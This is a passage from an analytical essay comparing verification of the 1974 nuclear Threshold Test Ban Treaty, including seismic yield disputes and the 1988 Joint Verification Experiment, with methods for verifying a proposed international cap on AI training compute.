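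A high limit therefore makes detection easy, but monitors have to know a. If their figure is wrong by 0.35, their estimate of the yield will be wrong by a factor of

10^(0.35 / 0.75) ≈ 2.9

and they could mistake a legal 150-kiloton test for one of about 440 kilotons. With the geological data and calibration yields in the 1974 protocol, they could work out a for each site, but the country they were monitoring supplied both.

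The 1990 protocol let each side collect its own evidence about the other's tests. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*, it allowed on-site inspection of tests with a planned yield above 35 kilotons, and both seismic and hydrodynamic measurement of those above 50 kilotons. The other side's inspectors could check the rock, and it could record the test at designated seismic stations inside the testing country, much closer to the explosion than its own stations.

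Hydrodynamic measurement required the most access. In the American method, CORRTEX, technicians lowered a cable into a hole near the nuclear device. The explosion's shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface recorded how quickly it got shorter. In rock of known properties, a faster shock wave means a larger yield. The testing country had to let its rival's technicians bring equipment to a secret test site and place a cable within metres of a weapon.

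These rights depended on the planned yield that the testing country declared. A government could have declared 30 kilotons, kept the inspectors away and set off 200. Distant seismometers would have recorded an explosion almost seven times the declared yield, which would have been hard to explain. Remote instruments could reveal a large understatement, and on-site instruments could measure a test near the limit more accurately.

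At known test sites, the 150-kiloton limit was harder to verify than a ban would have been, but it was easier to verify everywhere else. A one-kiloton cap would have been harder to verify than either, because monitors would have had to find small explosions and then measure them. MIRI's 10^24 FLOP cap is closer to the one-kiloton cap, because small clusters of chips can reach it.

### A training run leaves no single signal

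An explosion releases its energy in an instant, and seismometers on several continents record it. A training run adds up slowly. The time it takes is the total number of operations divided by the speed of the hardware. For 16 H100-equivalents at full rated speed and a run of 10^22 FLOP, this gives

10^22 / (16 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 630,000 seconds

or 7.3 days. Scher and colleagues get the same figure by assuming 8-bit operations, which the chip performs twice as fast, at half its rated speed.

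The next table repeats the calculation for larger clusters. The site descriptions come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of ways to enforce AI agreements.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | What the site might look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Not described |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | A 12-metre container with ordinary cooling units |
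| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | A building with air-cooled chillers, like a hospital's |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | A building with unusually large cooling equipment |

Real runs would often take two or three times as long, but a site with 10,000 chips could still exceed the cap in less than four days.

An inspector who visits for an afternoon can see that the chips are busy, but not how much computation the developer has already used to train the model. The operation that takes a run past 10^24 FLOP looks like the one before it. The developer can also pause the run and continue it a month later in another building. Inspectors therefore need continuous records, and a gap of a few days at a large site could hide an entire illegal run.

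Because training is slow, inspectors who find an illegal run after a week may be able to stop it before it reaches the cap, whereas monitors learn of an illegal nuclear test only after the explosion.

To enforce a cap, inspectors have to confirm the size of declared training runs, find undeclared ones, and distinguish training from other uses of the same chips.

### Checking the size of a declared run

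Suppose a developer reports a run of 10^24 FLOP. It can calculate this from the number of parameters and training tokens, as in the 6 × N × D formula, or from the hardware. For 1,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their rated speed for 30 days, the hardware method gives

1,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (2.6 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators compare the two, and perhaps add an estimate based on electricity use. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents draws about a megawatt, so it would use roughly 720 megawatt-hours in 30 days. If the bill showed 1,400 megawatt-hours, the developer would need to explain the difference.

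A regulator could start using this method now, but it is better at catching mistakes than fraud because the developer supplies most of the figures and can make them agree. Honest estimates can also differ by a factor of two. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap as implausible only when it exceeds a factor of ten, which is a very wide margin for enforcing a cap.

Cloud companies can provide a partly independent check. They already keep billing records of which chips a customer rents, for how long, and how the chips are connected. A regulator can use these records to calculate the largest training run the customer could have completed. However, a developer can split its work among several cloud companies or use its own data centre.

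Partial re-computation goes further. The developer saves copies of the model throughout the run and records the data used between them. An inspector picks two consecutive copies, repeats the training between them and checks whether the result matches. A match confirms that the developer did the declared work, and repeating the training shows how much computation that stretch takes. If the declared training would have kept only 600 of the 1,000 chips busy, the inspector can ask what the other 400 were doing.

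Yonadav Shavit proposed an early version of such a system in 2023. As Erben and colleagues describe it, chips would log their own activity, regulators would regularly inspect the logs, and governments would monitor the supply chain to keep track of the chips. Erben and colleagues think this could be highly effective, but say the technology isn't available yet.

Re-computation can also give slightly different results from the original run, for example because the chips add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The inspector therefore has to accept small differences, which a dishonest developer might exploit.

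### Finding undeclared runs at known sites

A developer might report one run accurately and do another on the same machines without reporting it. Mauricio Baker and colleagues listed this as a separate problem from hidden data centres in a 2025 framework, which *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) reproduces.

Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that records all traffic entering and leaving a data centre and turns each piece into a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. Inspectors store the codes, while the data stays with the developer. Later, the inspectors can pick some codes at random and demand the matching data, which a secure facility would check without showing it to them. The device also rewrites technical details such as packet timing, where the developer could hide a message.

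Neither side would have to trust a processor built by the other. Passive splitters in the optical cable would let the developer watch everything that goes to the inspectors. If a fraction p of the records is false and the inspectors check k at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks give a 96 per cent chance.

The illegal traffic could be much rarer than that. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Suppose a data centre sends out 10 terabytes a day and disguises the model as ordinary traffic once a year. About 0.004 per cent of the year's traffic would be illegal, and 3,200 checks would have a 12 per cent chance of catching it. The inspectors would need about 84,000 checks for a 96 per cent chance. They would also have to search people at the door, because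 140 gigabytes fits on a phone.

Cankaya and colleagues have designed the device but not built it. They estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would stop a developer from getting an illegal model out unnoticed, but not from training one. The developer could still use the model inside the building, but would have to smuggle out its output. Cankaya and colleagues say they are working on extra taps between the machines, which could record the training itself.

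### Finding hidden data centres

None of this works at a site inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail as the cluster needed gets smaller.

New chips are easier to track than existing ones because one company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored building. Scher and colleagues propose that every state submit a register of its clusters within 120 days, listing each chip's location, type and, where available, serial number. States would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

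The register would also limit how much training a country could do at known sites. But 1,000 chips that disappeared from a building just after one update could reach 10^24 FLOP long before the next, so inspectors would have to visit between updates or install cameras.

Finding the existing chips is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but located only 15 per cent of them in particular data centres. Epoch was looking only for large sites, so a government could do better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million chips might remain unaccounted for. A training run on one per cent of those chips could exceed MIRI's cap in a little over a day.

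Satellites can find the largest sites. Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It identified every one in his sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but missed all four of the smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. This is one open study with a small sample, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But apparently none of the operators were trying to hide their sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a government that was trying might conceal a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

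Electricity records have the same weakness. Data centres use power steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and refrigerated warehouses. A site with 100 chips uses about as much power as a medium-sized business, of which there are millions. A whistleblower could report a hidden site of any size, although a smaller site has fewer employees who might come forward.

Distant seismometers could detect a gross violation of the nuclear test yield limit even if the other side lied about everything else. Satellites can similarly help AI inspectors find very large data centres, but they show only that a building exists and perhaps how much heat it gives off, not whether its owner is training an illegal model or answering customers' questions.

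### Telling training from other uses

Most proposals would let companies keep running existing models, which uses many of the same chips as training. Scher and colleagues suggest using the network to separate running models from training them.

In the simplest form of training across many machines, each machine shares its proposed changes to every parameter after every step. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, that means about 140 gigabytes per step. Far less data leaves the machines when the finished model answers a customer's question. Cankaya and colleagues assume about 200 bytes per token, including packaging, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 200 kilobytes, and one training step could involve as much data as 700,000 such answers.

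Inspectors could therefore connect the machines with slow cables. At 25 gigabits a second, the bandwidth in MIRI's definition of a cluster, sending 140 gigabytes takes about 45 seconds, so the chips would be idle most of the time. Inspectors could also leave the fast cables in place and look for heavy traffic between machines.

This worked better with older training methods. Developers can now have machines train separately for a hundred steps or more before the machines share anything. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model this way on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. By the usual formula, that took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, well inside the band where MIRI would require permission. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its training generating answers, so a large part of the work looks like ordinary use.

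Slow connections between chips still make illegal training less efficient, but inspectors can't assume that chips connected this way are only answering questions. They would also need workload records and re-computation.

| Method | Size of declared runs | Undeclared runs | Training or other use | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | Give an upper limit | Reveal missing chips | No help | No international register; Epoch AI's public data is partial |
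| Site inspection | Can check hardware and records | Works at known sites | Helps, if inspectors can see the workload | Routine at nuclear sites, untested for an AI treaty |
| Workload records | Yes | Only if they cover every chip | Yes, if accurate | Cloud companies keep some; tamper-proof logs are designs |
| Partial re-computation | Yes | Can expose unexplained chip time | Yes, for the part repeated | No system ready for data centres |
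| Network limits | No | Make them slower | Partly | Slow cables exist; the traffic-recording device is a design |

The table shows considerable experience with nuclear verification. According to Scher and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. But a seal can show that nobody has opened a container of uranium, while a data centre has to keep working during the inspection.

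In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about computation in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Their plan needs special hardware in each data centre and a second data centre, trusted by both sides, to do the checking. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency and that the rules would apply to secret military systems.

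AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic, arguing that inspectors who work alongside staff, question them and examine the hardware could make unapproved runs extremely difficult to hide. That seems plausible for a large commercial data centre with cooperative owners, but much less so for a military site, and inspections don't help with hidden sites.

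MIRI's draft does not depend on the better technology arriving on time. If inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors then only have to confirm that they stay off.

### Would it be easier to ban large clusters?

A ban on all training would be far less simple than a full nuclear test ban. Inspectors would still have to tell training from other computing, and they would also have to look for training runs small enough to do on a laptop.

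A ban on large clusters would be simpler to verify than a cap on training compute. Inspectors could count the chips in a building on any day, without reading the code, reconstructing what the machines had done earlier, or determining whether they were training a model or running one.

A cap is hard to verify because a cluster too small for satellites to find reliably can still exceed it. Suppose governments banned clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find. A cluster just below that limit could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, which is 300 times MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP. To make a run of 10^24 FLOP take at least six months, governments would have to ban clusters of more than about 64 chips, and satellites can't find clusters that small.

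A cluster limit that satellites can help to check therefore suits a much higher training cap. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a 2025 proposal by Miotti and others would ban both training runs above 10^27 FLOP and clusters faster than 10^19 operations a second. A cluster at that speed limit, equal to about 10,000 H100 chips, would need more than three years to reach the training cap.

At MIRI's much lower level, a cluster ban would spare inspectors most of the work inside known data centres but leave them with the same search for hidden ones. They would also have to watch for developers who linked many small clusters over the internet. The ban would also shut down the large data centres that run today's AI services, whereas MIRI's draft would keep them open under inspection.

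## How is compliance judged when measurement is imprecise?

Every inspection method produces an estimate, and an estimate near the limit can easily fall on the wrong side of it. Under the 1974 treaty, a weapons laboratory might plan a test of 145 kilotons and get 160, which would be a real but unintended breach. Or the test might yield 145 kilotons as planned, and a seismologist on another continent might mistakenly estimate 160 from the ground waves even though no breach had occurred.

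The two governments agreed on a rule for weapons laboratories' errors in predicting a test's yield. The rule did not cover errors in estimating the yield from seismic data, which the governments argued about for much of the 1980s.

### When a test misses its planned yield

Designers can't calculate a yield exactly before a test, and they have sometimes been badly wrong. In 1954 an American thermonuclear device called Bravo released 15 megatons, more than twice what its designers expected, according to *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Designers had far more experience by the 1970s, but a laboratory that aimed for exactly 150 kilotons would still have exceeded that yield about half the time.

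Soviet officials raised the problem in the spring of 1974 and suggested some kind of "mistakes" understanding. The two sides worked out the text in talks that autumn and in the spring of 1976, and the FAS history prints it in full. Both promised to make every effort to comply, but they recognised "technical uncertainties associated with predicting the precise yields" of tests and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Such a breach would still cause concern, and either side could request consultations about it. The United States added that it would review each breach to make sure it was not part of a general attempt to exceed the limit.

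The understanding went to the Senate with the treaty in July 1976, so it was public. It became known as the "whoops" clause (van der Vink and Paine, *The Politics of Verification*, 1993).

The understanding refers to "predicting" yields, so it excuses a laboratory whose explosion turns out bigger than planned. It doesn't set out how the other side should treat a seismic reading of 160 kilotons, define "slight", or name anyone to decide whether a breach was intentional.

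The understanding let a country use most of the range below the 150-kiloton limit, but not aim many tests at the limit itself. For example, a laboratory that conducts ten large tests a year, with predictions typically off by 10 per cent, would exceed the limit about five times if it planned each test for 150 kilotons, but only about once or twice if it planned each for 135. The United States nevertheless decided to test weapons with design yields up to 150 kilotons, which would fit the understanding only if it held just a few such tests each year or could predict their yields unusually well.

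The Office of Technology Assessment noted that a government could deliberately hold one or two tests slightly over the limit and explain them as accidents. It advised choosing a limit where a small excess would not matter much. The 150-kiloton limit seems to meet that condition, since a test of 165 kilotons has a blast radius only about 3 per cent larger.

### Estimating a yield from outside

Seismologists describe the accuracy of a yield estimate with a factor of uncertainty. If their method is accurate to a factor of 2, 95 per cent of their readings of a 150-kiloton explosion will fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and about half will fall between 118 and 190. The 5 per cent outside the wider range are split equally between the two ends, so a legal 150-kiloton test will read above 300 kilotons in 2.5 per cent of cases.

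A government has to decide what reading would make it accuse the other side. If it chose 150 kilotons, half of all legal tests at the limit would set off the alarm. If it chose 300, only one in 40 would. But even that adds up over many tests. With 15 tests a year at exactly 150 kilotons, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.975^15 ≈ 32%

A country that never broke the treaty would face a false accusation about one year in three. This assumes fifteen tests a year near the 150-kiloton limit, which is on the high side because many tests were much smaller. The United States averaged about 16 underground explosions of all sizes a year between the start of the limit and ratification, and the Soviet Union about 20, based on the figures in van der Vink and Paine.

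An alarm at 300 kilotons would also miss most real violations. A test with a true yield of 200 kilotons would read above 300 only about 13 per cent of the time. The table shows the benefit of more precise measurement. In each row, the alarm level is the reading that a legal 150-kiloton test would exceed 2.5 per cent of the time.

| Estimates good to a factor of | Alarm level | Chance of catching 200 kilotons | 250 kilotons | 300 kilotons |
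|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 kilotons | 13% | 30% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 225 kilotons | 28% | 69% | 92% |
| 1.3 | 195 kilotons | 57% | 97% | Over 99% |

(These figures assume that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Real errors probably don't follow it closely at the extremes.)

The Office of Technology Assessment compared the problem to enforcing a speed limit. Police don't stop a driver clocked at 58.7 miles an hour in a 55 zone, because speedometers and radar are both slightly inaccurate, but they do stop one clocked at 65. It suggested that, by the same standard, a reading of about 180 to 190 kilotons would point to a likely violation of the 150-kiloton limit. This approach works only with good instruments. If readings above 185 kilotons were flagged, a method with a factor-of-1.3 uncertainty would wrongly flag about 6 per cent of tests at the limit, and one with a factor-of-2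 uncertainty would wrongly flag about 28 per cent.

In early 1987 the Defense Department told senators that a Soviet test with an estimated yield of 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" have a true yield as high as 300. A 300-kiloton explosion has only about one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or less, and two in a row have one chance in 1,600, but the department's wording makes a violation sound almost certain. A government that wanted to cheat also couldn't count on a low reading, since a 300-kiloton test is just as likely to be measured above 600 as below 150.

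This is also why reviewing breaches for a pattern made sense. Suppose a country conducts 15 tests a year, all at 200 kilotons, and the other side's estimates are good to a factor of 2. If the errors are random, they partly cancel, and the average of 15 readings is good to a factor of

2^(1/√15) ≈ 1.2

The monitors could therefore raise an alarm when a country's average reading for the year exceeds about 180 kilotons. They would catch this cheating country 88 per cent of the time, and would wrongly accuse an honest one that tested at the limit only 2.5 per cent of the time. If they instead raised an alarm at any single reading above 300 kilotons, they would catch the cheating country about as often but wrongly accuse the honest one 32 per cent of the time.

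Averaging does not remove an error that pushes every reading in the same direction. If the formula for converting seismic waves into kilotons is wrong, more readings only make the monitors more confident of the wrong answer. The American government had this problem when estimating the yields of Soviet tests.

### The charge of "likely" violations

American seismologists had worked out their formula from explosions in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of an explosion's seismic energy, while the cold, solid rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. A Soviet explosion therefore looked much larger than an American one of the same yield.

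This was already known. In 1965 the United States had exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave its yield as 300 kilotons.

When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration later protested in private, and Moscow rejected the complaint. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula for estimating yields needed a correction for the different rock at Soviet test sites, according to van der Vink and Paine. But the panel recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet yields.

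Suppose the full correction should have been 0.35 units of magnitude. Half of it would leave an error of 0.175, and with the slope of 0.75 in the usual formula, estimates would be too high by a factor of

10^(0.175 / 0.75) ≈ 1.7

A legal test of 150 kilotons would then be measured, on average, at about 257 kilotons. From 1981 to 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

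The Heritage Foundation, by contrast, said that the Carter administration introduced the correction to avoid confronting Moscow, and that tests which had looked like 300 kilotons immediately became legal. Within a year, it said, the Soviet Union was testing at levels that again appeared to be about twice the limit. That sequence does look as if Soviet scientists had noticed the change and taken advantage of it.

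But the half-sized correction could explain most of the apparent excess. If the formula had originally overstated Soviet yields by a factor of 2.9, as in the example above, a reading of 300 kilotons after the correction would mean a true yield of about 175. If it had overstated them as much as it did for Longshot, the true yield would be about 155. These estimates are rough, and the error measured in Alaska may not apply to Kazakhstan, but they suggest that the tests were near the limit or modestly over it rather than double it.

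In 1988, the Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 and found that about 10, depending on the method, had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. All were within the scatter that seismologists would expect from tests at or below the limit. When seismologists applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed it. Random error alone would put about 10 of 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons over the limit. The office's report concluded that Soviet testing was consistent with compliance.

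Evernden and Marsh's *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987) had already blamed the overestimates, and the "incorrect claims of Soviet cheating", on the failure to allow properly for differences between the two test sites. These sources are less independent than they look. Van der Vink directed the 1988 study before he and Paine wrote about the dispute, and Evernden took part in the study's workshops. Paine worked for an environmental group that had arranged its own seismic stations near the test sites.

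The best support comes from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, which designed and tested warheads and so had little reason to make a test ban look easier to verify. It was one of the first to analyse the distribution of Soviet yields, and in February 1987 its head of treaty verification told senators that the Soviet Union seemed to be observing a limit consistent with the treaty.

This means that the American charge of likely violations had little evidence to support it. It doesn't prove that every Soviet test was legal, because measurement scatter can make a 190-kiloton test look like 150 kilotons, just as it can make a 150-kiloton test look like 190.

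The administration kept making the charge anyway. In June 1988 the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told Congress that the evidence had grown stronger. Asked to explain, he said the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, which was why it called violations likely. He was treating the lack of a good measurement as evidence of cheating. In February 1990 the Bush administration quietly dropped the word "likely" and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" that some tests had been too large.

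There was an odd circularity in all this. The calibration yields promised in the treaty's original protocol would have helped to correct the formula, but the two countries had to exchange them only after ratification. Several senators held back from ratifying because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields. The exchange finally took place in June 1988, twelve years after the limit took effect. (Many experts doubted that the Soviet figures would be worth much unless someone could check them.)

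The United States also came to demand more accurate measurement. In 1974 American officials accepted yield estimates with an uncertainty of a factor of 2, because they expected to notice sustained cheating and thought a single larger test would bring little military advantage. By the late 1980s the Reagan administration wanted a factor of 1.3, the same accuracy it claimed for CORRTEX, its new on-site method. Better measurement is worth having, but nobody had shown that the treaty had become useless without it.

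### How accurately can anyone count training compute?

A weapons laboratory learns the yield of a test only after the explosion, so it can exceed a limit by accident. AI developers don't have that excuse, because a training program repeats nearly the same calculation hundreds of thousands of times, and the developer can count the operations and stop before reaching the cap.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 4.2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If each training step covers 4 million tokens, it takes 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP, so a developer that stops one step too late exceeds a cap of 10^24 FLOP by less than 0.0002%.

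A developer may still miscount by mistake, because its counter has a bug or because it leaves out steps that it repeated after a machine broke down. Such errors should usually be small. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, chips failed about every three hours, but Erben and colleagues report that this cut the efficiency of training by only an estimated 1 per cent. A developer that planned to finish 5 per cent below the cap would rarely go over by accident.

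Outsiders have a much harder time estimating training compute. An outsider who starts from the hardware may be able to find out how many chips a developer used and for how long, but not the utilisation, meaning the share of their rated speed that the chips actually achieved. Utilisation is typically 20 to 60 per cent for language models. Over 30 days, 1,000 H100 chips perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP at 20 per cent and about 1.5 × 10^24 at 60 per cent. If the cap lies between those figures, the same chips could complete either a legal or an illegal run in that time, and the two might look identical from outside.

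The number format adds to the uncertainty, because a developer may use both 8-bit and 16-bit operations in one run. If inspectors can't tell which operations used which format, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smaller one, which may overstate the total. Inspectors using the hardware method also can't tell which operations belong to a run if the chips were doing other work at the same time.

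The other method, the 6 × N × D formula, can be very accurate for someone who knows the model's parameters and training data. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 per cent below the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation that also allows for the length of the training texts. But developers often keep these figures secret, so outsiders have to guess. If a model uses only a tenth of its parameters for each token and an outsider counts them all, the estimate will be ten times too high.

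The two methods can give estimates that differ by a factor of 2. That makes them about as accurate as the seismic estimates of nuclear yield in 1974, but their errors are of a more dangerous kind.

Much of the error in seismic yield estimates is random, so the country conducting a test can't exploit it. To exploit the systematic error, Soviet scientists would have had to know how the American formula was wrong, and the United States kept its exact figures classified. An AI developer, by contrast, knows its own utilisation, the share of its chips' peak performance that a training run achieves. If inspectors assume 40 per cent and the developer achieves 55, a run of almost 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP will appear to just meet a cap of 10^24. The developer can repeat this on later runs, and averaging the estimates won't reveal the excess.

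The remedy for imprecise measurement is to let inspectors see the inputs to training, as Article IV would allow in the version of MIRI's treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website. With the training code, the data and a count of the steps completed, they should be able to estimate the compute used to within a few per cent.

European rules accept much less precision. A developer may use either method as long as the result is accurate to within 30 per cent, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The developer must also record how it made the estimate, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. A model reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore be slightly above the 10^25 threshold. This hardly matters when the worst result is that a developer takes on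 its legal duties a little late.

Disagreements over what to count are a bigger problem than measurement error. If five models trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP each are merged, an inspector may count them as one model of 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP or as five separate runs, depending on whose definition the inspector uses. The two results differ by a factor of five even when every measurement is perfect.

In the similar American dispute over Soviet tests, people could accept the same recordings and still disagree about how to convert them into kilotons. A few explosions of known yield could reveal the correct conversion for the rock under Kazakhstan. But no experiment can show whether a discarded training run should count towards a cap, so negotiators have to choose an answer and write it down before anyone alleges a violation.

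### Should a compute cap have a tolerance clause?

Erben and colleagues point out that even careful compute estimates are approximate, and suggest that reporting standards could allow a margin of error. A cap might need one too, but copying the 1976 understanding would be a mistake.

If a treaty excused training runs up to 30 per cent over 10^24 FLOP, an AI developer would plan for 1.3 × 10^24 and stop there, making that the new cap. The developer would not face the risk that a nuclear weapons designer did, of aiming for the tolerated range above a yield threshold and going well beyond it.

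It would be better to keep the legal limit at 10^24 FLOP and allow for measurement error only when deciding whether to allege a violation. If inspectors can estimate a run's compute only to within 30 per cent, they shouldn't allege a violation until their estimate passes 1.3 × 10^24, but a developer who used 1.1 × 10^24 would still be breaking the rule. The margin could shrink to a few per cent for runs where inspectors have the code and the logs.

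A slight excess would probably do little harm. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, 30 per cent more compute is worth

log(1.3) / log(3) ≈ 0.24 years

of progress, or less than three months. A cap so close to the danger level that 30 per cent made the difference would fail within the year anyway.

The nuclear allowance of one or two breaches a year also wouldn't transfer well. It suited two governments that each ran their own tests. If an AI treaty gave the same allowance to every developer, a country with 30 developers could excuse up to 60 breaches a year. If it gave the allowance to each country, one careless company could use up the whole allowance. Since developers can count compute so precisely, a repeated "accident" ought to be suspicious. Under MIRI's system, inspectors could refuse the next run of a developer that repeatedly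 exceeded the cap.

*Article IV* makes no exception for small or accidental breaches of the cap. If a state discovers a run above the cap, it must halt the run and report it to the inspectorate, and the developer may resume only with the inspectorate's approval. Inspectors have some flexibility before a run starts, when they can approve a set of minor changes to the training procedure. The article doesn't specify how far a run may exceed the developer's own estimate if it stays below the cap.

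The duty to halt is practical, since a developer that notices it has passed the cap can stop training within minutes. But it depends on people reporting their own mistakes. Under MIRI's November 2025 draft, the parties are to assume that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence. That is sensible for a run at ten times the cap, which would need ten times the chips or time and could hardly be an accident. It makes much less sense for a company that finds a bug in its counter and realises it went over by 2 per cent. An engineer there would have to choose between reporting the overrun, which governments would treat as an attempt to build superintelligence, and quietly correcting the log.

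A narrow exception for small overruns could make developers more willing to report them. It might cover only declared training runs that exceed the cap by less than 5 per cent and that the developer reports within a day or two. The developer should gain nothing from the excess, so inspectors could require it to go back to the last copy of the model saved below the cap and destroy everything produced after it. Nuclear testing had no equivalent remedy, because a weapons laboratory couldn't give back the knowledge it had gained from an oversized test.

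This would work only if inspectors could find every later copy before someone moved it out of reach. Even one breach might be too many if it was large enough to produce a dangerous model, and consultations afterwards would help little. *Article IV* requires a state to halt an illegal run still under way, but has no rule for what to do with the model if training has already finished.

Governments would also have to agree on who judges a suspected breach. Under the 1974 treaty, each side judged the other from its own instruments, and the American government kept making an accusation that its own weapons laboratory's analysis did not support. MIRI's proposed inspectorate would be a partial improvement, because inspectors from rival countries would examine the same records. But if it concluded that a declared run broke the rules, it would send the evidence to all the parties under Article IV,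 and they would determine whether a violation occurred. Political interests could still affect their judgment, so agreeing on the counting rules and alarm levels in advance would help.

Inspectors should also treat an alarm as a reason to look more closely, and not yet as an accusation. Suppose they watch 100 runs a year at the cap from outside, with estimates good to a factor of 2 and an alarm at 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Even if every developer is honest and the errors are random, the chance of at least one false alarm is

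1 − 0.975^100 ≈ 92%

In the 1980s, suspicious yield readings often went unresolved because nobody could repeat the same explosion with better instruments in place. If an AI developer has kept its logs and saved copies of the model, however, inspectors can rerun part of the training before anyone alleges a violation.

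## What did the 1988 joint experiment show, and could AI copy it?

By 1987 the American and Soviet governments had argued for about ten years over the size of Soviet nuclear tests, but neither had ever measured an explosion at the other's test site. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, each country set off one nuclear device at its own site while scientists from the other measured the yield. Some people who want an agreement on AI now cite the experiment as a model.

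### Two methods and two treaties

The Reagan administration had pressed since 1983 to measure Soviet tests hydrodynamically, from the shock wave close to the explosion, as Lamb (1988) recounts in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*. Soviet negotiators preferred seismic measurement.

The argument about instruments was partly an argument about which treaty to have. Seismometers can detect an unannounced test, so they help to enforce a full ban, which Moscow wanted. Washington backed the hydrodynamic method, which can monitor only a threshold. Its instrument has to sit within metres of the device, so the host must announce the test weeks ahead and let the other side in. Lamb, a physicist, points out that this makes the method useless for monitoring a full ban.

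In April 1987 the Soviet Union suggested experiments at both test sites to compare the methods. That year weapons scientists from both countries joined the diplomats in Geneva, and at the Washington summit in December Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to go ahead. Reagan said in a statement on the day of the first test that the purpose was to help the two sides agree on effective verification for the 1974 treaty (Reagan Library, 1988).

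The Soviet side had first proposed that each country bring its own nuclear device to the other's site. The visitors would then have known roughly what yield to expect and could have checked both methods against it. The governments decided instead that each host would explode its own device, which left the visitors with no independent figure. The two sides therefore agreed to treat one of the hydrodynamic readings, from a cable in the same hole as the device, as the true yield for the experiment, even though the hydrodynamic method was itself being tested.

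### How CORRTEX works

There are three ways to measure the yield of an underground explosion. Chemists can analyse what the nuclear reactions leave behind, but this may require some knowledge of the weapon's design and can reveal more about it, so governments don't usually consider it for treaties. Hydrodynamic methods work within the first few thousandths of a second, when the shock wave is so strong that the rock around the device behaves like a fluid. Seismometers record the ground waves that the shock becomes as it weakens further out, which usually carry less than 5 per cent of the explosion's energy.

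The device for a 150-kiloton test sits about 650 metres underground. For routine monitoring, the Americans planned to drill a slightly deeper second hole, with its bottom no more than about 10 metres from the device, and lower an electrical cable into it. A CORRTEX recorder at the surface sends a pulse down the cable every 10 to 90 microseconds. The pulse travels at about 200,000 kilometres a second and bounces back from the end. The shock wave crushes and short-circuits the cable, so the next pulse returns sooner. From the timing, the recorder can locate the crushed point to within about 5 centimetres.

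If the cable runs d metres to one side of the device, and the shock wave has crushed x metres of it since first contact, the wave has travelled a distance of

R = √(d² + x²)

The analysts then need the yield that would put the shock wave at that distance at that moment. The formula from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, in one version, is

R = 6.29 × W^(1/3) × (t / W^(1/3))^0.475

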